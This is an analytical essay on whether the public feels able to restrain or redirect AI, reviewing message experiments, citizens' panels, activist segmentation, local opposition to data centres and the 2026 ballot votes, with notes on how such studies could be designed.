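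But those protesters wanted the state to lift restrictions that everyone living under them could see. A Chinese campaign to slow AI would have to persuade people that a technology they find useful, and that the Communist Party promotes, is advancing too fast. As Wang points out, China lacks the independent journalists, lawyers and unions who have made that case in the United States.

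## What changes people's sense of control, and whether they act

Campaigners in the United States are free to argue that people could slow or redirect AI, and some have tested which arguments to use. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the FrameWorks Institute ran three online survey experiments with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 adults, and published the results in 2026. Dynata recruited the participants from opt-in sources, using quotas for traits such as age and education, and the answers were not weighted.

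### Messages about who controls AI

In each survey, a randomly chosen control group read nothing. Everyone else read one of several short messages, which they had to look at for at least 30 seconds. All participants then answered the same questions.

Twelve of the statements participants rated were about efficacy: four on the government, four on corporations, and four on what "we, as a society" can do about AI. The first two sets measure proxy efficacy and the last measures collective efficacy, so someone who expects nothing from Congress or AI companies could still express some faith in the public. But every statement was about reducing bias in AI. A person might think society can make hiring software fairer and still doubt that it can slow the development of more powerful systems.

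Two of the messages in the third survey described the people who choose an AI system's data, design it, test it and interpret its results. One added that these people live in a biased society and pass its biases on. Participants who read either message agreed less than the control group that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% for one and 6.2% for the other.

These effects are small, and the institute's graph appears to mark one of them as only marginally significant. Chance findings are also more likely than in the 2018 experiment on China, because testing 14 messages on about nine scores makes about 126 comparisons, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if no message worked. The messages also nearly gave participants the answer, since participants read that humans are involved at every stage and then rated statements such as "Humans aren't necessary to develop AI."

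The institute doesn't report that the messages it recommends increased collective efficacy, or confidence in government or companies. Advocates, its audience, would want to know about such a gain, so the messages probably didn't produce one large enough to detect. People can learn that humans run AI without concluding that they can influence those humans.

The FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups were more encouraging. In August 2023, 36 people took part in six online discussions. According to the institute, reading a definition of AI as a computer process seemed to give them a sense that humans could decide how best to use it. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over", and they seemed reassured to read that it isn't conscious. The sessions had no comparison group, and people in a guided discussion may go along with the text in front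 of them.

People who expect AI to escape human control would object to that reassurance. The definition describes AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, without human awareness. But a system can be hard to control without being aware of anything, just as a chess program can beat its user. "Finding patterns" also describes how a model learns better than what it can do once trained.

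The messages also predate today's AI systems. The last survey ended about four months after ChatGPT's release, and according to one message, humans are eventually required to interpret and use AI's results. Agents such as OpenClaw now carry out tasks themselves. If a message makes people feel more in control by understating what AI can do, it may also make them less interested in restraining AI. A question in the first survey could have been used to test this. It covered how much people would support halting AI development at existing companies until an independent assessment was complete, but the institute hasn't published the answers.

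The institute says it left technical detail out of the definition on purpose, to give the public a starting point. It thinks that fears of a machine takeover draw attention away from harms that are already happening, many of them from scoring systems used in policing, child welfare and health insurance. The definition suits those systems well, because an official decided to use the software and can decide to stop. The institute also warns that people may take "pattern-finding" to mean "objective", so it recommends explaining bias at the same time.

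Diffusion's focus groups in Britain give this strategy some support, since the participants who talked about machines outrunning humanity tended to be resigned. The messages are easier to defend in a campaign about welfare software than in one about the most capable models, because people dispute whether humans will stay in control of those models.

### Workshops and citizens' panels

*How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, from the British research and innovation foundation Nesta, describes 18 small-group sessions with 137 people in autumn 2025. The sessions were about Magic Notes, a tool that records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to correct. Participants learned about AI in general and then about the tool, discussed its risks and possible safeguards, and voted.

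After the discussion, 74% of the 101 participants chosen to reflect the general public thought the benefits of Magic Notes outweighed the risks, and 11% disagreed. Nesta hadn't asked this question beforehand, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Before the discussion, 13% were satisfied with the existing social care process. TechRound, a technology news site, compared the two figures as evidence that involvement can change people's views. But they measure different opinions, and someone who thinks the existing process is broken has more reason to welcome a tool that might improve it.

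Nesta did ask one relevant question twice. The share of participants who trusted public-sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 46% at the start to 58% at the end, a net gain of about 16 of the 136 people who answered. The participants were somewhat more trusting than the public to begin with, since TechRound reports that 40% gave the same answer in a national survey of more than 2,000 adults.

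To show that a discussion caused a change, a study needs a similar group that answers the same questions at the same times without taking part. The effect is then

$$(\text{participants after} - \text{participants before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

In Nesta's workshops, the figure rose 12 points, from 46 to 58, but there was no comparison group. Sixteen people might have changed their answers because of the discussion or out of politeness to their hosts.

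The workshops didn't produce approval for every tool, however. In an earlier round, 144 people considered Consult, a government tool that sorts public responses to official consultations into themes. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* found that 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. More than three-quarters still worried that somebody could manipulate the model, even after hearing how its developers planned to address this. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*, participants' comfort with public-sector AI rose by 12% and their trust by 11%, so trust in the state can grow even among people unconvinced by a particular tool.

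Participants could influence the conditions for using Magic Notes but could not reject it. More than 100 councils were already piloting the tool, and several groups said the public should have been consulted first. Nesta reports that the developers of both tools accepted every recommendation. This may not have required them to change much, because the company behind Magic Notes said it was already working on many of the recommendations. The government team behind Consult agreed to test alternatives to OpenAI's model and measure the tool's environmental impact, which sounds like more of a concession.

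Evidence from a panel in Greater Manchester comes closer to measuring personal efficacy. Latham and Crockett, who helped to develop the panel, describe four sessions at which businesses and researchers presented AI products or ideas and members questioned them intensively. Afterwards, members reported more confidence in questioning businesses and researchers. But people who volunteer for such a panel are probably more confident than most to begin with, and members reported only on their own skill at asking questions, so they could still have believed that the companies would ignore them.

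Citizens' panels also show that people can believe AI is here to stay and still try to influence it. After a Belgian panel on AI, a participant named Jonny wrote a poem, reproduced by Missions Publiques, telling the country's decision-makers that "a world without AI is gone" and urging them to "make the right choices".

Stanford University has run discussions that include the comparison group Nesta lacked. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the rules in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about things like jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 for the national sample and 67 for Colorado. The national groups are large enough to reveal a substantial effect, but the Colorado groups could easily differ by 15 points by chance.

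Even a well-designed discussion depends on its organisers, who choose the subject, the briefing materials and the experts. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, which makes chatbots. The forum surveyed 1,545 people in four countries before and after they discussed AI chatbots. A company may sincerely want to know what its users think, but it is unlikely to ask them whether it should stop making its product.

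### Who says they would act

People who are more confident after a workshop may still never write to a legislator. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the people most likely to take civic action on AI. They used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, from the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Trippenbach and Scala work for the foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI.

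Respondents placed themselves on a scale between two opposed statements, for fifteen pairs of statements. The researchers condensed these answers into a smaller set of scores, and a statistical model sorted people into 20 groups. For each person, the model calculates the probability of belonging to group *k*:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(x)}$$

Here *x* is the person's scores, π*ₖ* is the group's share of the population, and *fₖ*(*x*) measures how typical those scores are of the group. Suppose a woman's answers fit two groups equally well and no others, and one group is three times as large as the other. Under the model, she has a 75% chance of belonging to the larger group, and the researchers count her as a member of it. Group membership is therefore uncertain for some people. The researchers also chose the groups' names themselves.

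Trippenbach and colleagues describe two groups as the easiest to mobilise:

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI avidly and are often well educated. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they join protests much more often than average.
- "World Guardians" are more affluent and slightly older. They worry less about their own jobs and more about future generations, vote at high rates and sign petitions, and 60% of them think AI is under-regulated.

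The researchers selected these groups partly because their members already vote, sign petitions and protest, so the study can't show that concern about AI leads to action. It can only help campaigners find politically active people who also worry about AI. Those people are not the most worried. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects, but concern alone doesn't give people the time or experience to organise.

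The study also suggests that feeling powerless does not necessarily stop people from protesting. Respondents described technological change as something that happens to them, and the urbanites in focus groups saw AI as part of a wider loss of control. Yet the urbanites were among the most likely to protest.

In October 2025 the researchers also tested which messages might move people to act. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about human extinction did worst.

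Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these explanations on AI. The poll also compares its 18 messages only with one another, so the ranking doesn't show whether all, some or none of them would get people to sign anything. And people are often wrong about what would persuade them.

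The jobs messages succeeded, but people in the focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, though they cared a great deal about their work. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This sense of personal efficacy may discourage collective action, because people who think a course in AI will save their jobs have less reason to campaign for its regulation.

### Why data centres are different

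Opposition to data centres is the clearest test of whether people act on AI when they think it could work. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area.

| Group | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 49% | 31% |
| Democrats | 17% | 57% | 38% |
| Independents | 16% | 54% | 36% |
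| Republicans | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Only 7% strongly supported new data centres, and more than four times as many strongly opposed them. This matters because people who attend hearings tend to have strong feelings. More Republicans opposed local data centres than supported them, although Republicans are less likely than Democrats to call for AI regulation.

A data centre is like the planned road in the first section. It has an address, and it often needs approval from a local board that meets on a known date. Residents can see whether they have won. They also avoid the argument about China, because no one on a county board expects China to build a data centre nearby if the county refuses one.

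Taking part in a local decision is also more likely to be worth a person's time than trying to influence a national one. Suppose a resident expects a data centre to cost her $10,000 through noise and a lower house price, and thinks her presence at the hearing has one chance in 500 of changing the decision. Attending is then worth $20 to her. If she had one chance in ten million of changing the decision on a national AI law, the law would have to save her $200 million for an evening spent on it to be worth as much. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion.

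Campaigning for a national law would make sense for someone who counts the benefits to everybody. If the law were worth $100 each to 100 million people, a one-in-ten-million chance of passing it would be worth $1,000. Campaigns on distant issues therefore rely on people who care about strangers or enjoy taking part, while a campaign against a data centre can also recruit neighbours who care only about their own street.

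Local opponents of data centres can cite the record number of cancellations in early 2026, and Axios reports that the bank Jefferies thought the setbacks were reducing investors' confidence. But that number doesn't show how many projects the opponents stopped. Developers also cancel projects because they can't get electricity or money. And if companies proposed twice as many data centres as the year before, twice as many would fail even if each one's chances were unchanged. A better measure would compare the share of proposals that fail in places with organised opposition to the share in similar places without it.

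Success against data centres is also weak evidence that people feel they can restrain AI itself, since most opponents have local reasons such as utility bills. In Annenberg's survey, 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14% a positive one. Residents who keep a data centre out of their town may feel powerful locally but still feel helpless about what the company trains elsewhere. Campaigners who want to slow AI would need these residents to see the two as part of the same cause.

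### AI in the November 2026 elections

In spring 2026, Axios wrote that if AI were a candidate for office, it would be "losing in a landslide". In November, Americans could vote on something similar through ballot measures on data centres. These votes are better evidence than polls because people had to turn out and the results had legal consequences.

The opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 votes probably overstates opposition to data centres across the country. Organisers tend to put a measure on the ballot where they expect it to pass, so places that welcome data centres were less likely to hold a vote.

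Talking Points Memo argued that the backlash also helped Democrats win the midterms. That is plausible, because people who turned out for a local measure could also vote for a candidate, and Annenberg's figures suggest that opposing data centres could win over some Republicans. But the president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, so Democrats would have expected gains even without the backlash.

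An issue changes someone's vote for a candidate only if they care about it enough and see a difference between the candidates. AI had come last of 13 issues in the September poll of voters, and voters were almost evenly split over which party would handle it better. AI may still have decided a few close races in places with a disputed data centre, where people cared more and the candidates could disagree about something specific.

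Researchers could estimate the effect on candidates by comparing counties. If the Democratic share of the vote had risen by six points since the last midterms in counties with a disputed data centre, and by four points in otherwise similar counties, the dispute might have added two points. That estimate would be too high if companies had proposed data centres in places already moving towards the Democrats, such as growing suburbs, so the researchers would also have to check that the two sets of counties had shifted by similar amounts in earlier elections.

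### Whether powerlessness or anger matters more

Bandura's theory predicts that people who feel powerless will act less. A rival view is that powerlessness makes people angry and angry people act more. Diffusion's evidence from Britain fits the rival view slightly better, because the least trusting group was among the most active. But both could be true. If anger leads some people to act while hopelessness stops others, a survey might find no link between feeling powerless and acting, even though each feeling has a strong effect.

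The direction of causation is also unclear. People can use doubt as an excuse for not acting. Residents who block a data centre also probably feel more powerful afterwards, so confidence may result from action as well as lead to it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to read different articles and then offering everyone a real petition to sign. One article would describe how an AI company broke its safety promises, to make readers angry. Another would describe how a public campaign forced a company to change course, to make them hopeful. The invented signing rates below show what each theory predicts.

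| What people read | Only hope matters | Only anger matters | People need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither article | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The broken promises | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| The successful campaign | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Both articles | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The second FrameWorks Institute survey came close to this design. Some participants read a criticism of how companies and society handle AI, some read a hopeful vision of AI that serves the public, some read both, and a control group read nothing. But the survey measured attitudes and voting intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, and the institute hasn't published a comparison of the hopeful and critical messages.

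The survey was also too small to measure action. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference *d* in a share of about *p*:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

A study needs about 1,900 people in each group to distinguish a signing rate of 4% from one of 6%. If the FrameWorks Institute divided its second sample equally, each group had about 225. Most surveys about AI have the same problem, because few people take political action on it and a small group will include only a handful who do.

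A single article is also a weak substitute for years of experience with governments and companies, so longer studies could follow the same people over time. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* draws on a large experiment in public deliberation whose researchers asked participants a year later, during the midterm elections, whether the discussion had influenced their votes. A similar study of AI could invite a random half of its volunteers to a discussion, measure everyone's sense of control before and after, and check a year later who had done anything. Researchers wouldn't have to rely entirely on people's memories, since American states keep records of who voted, though not of how they voted.
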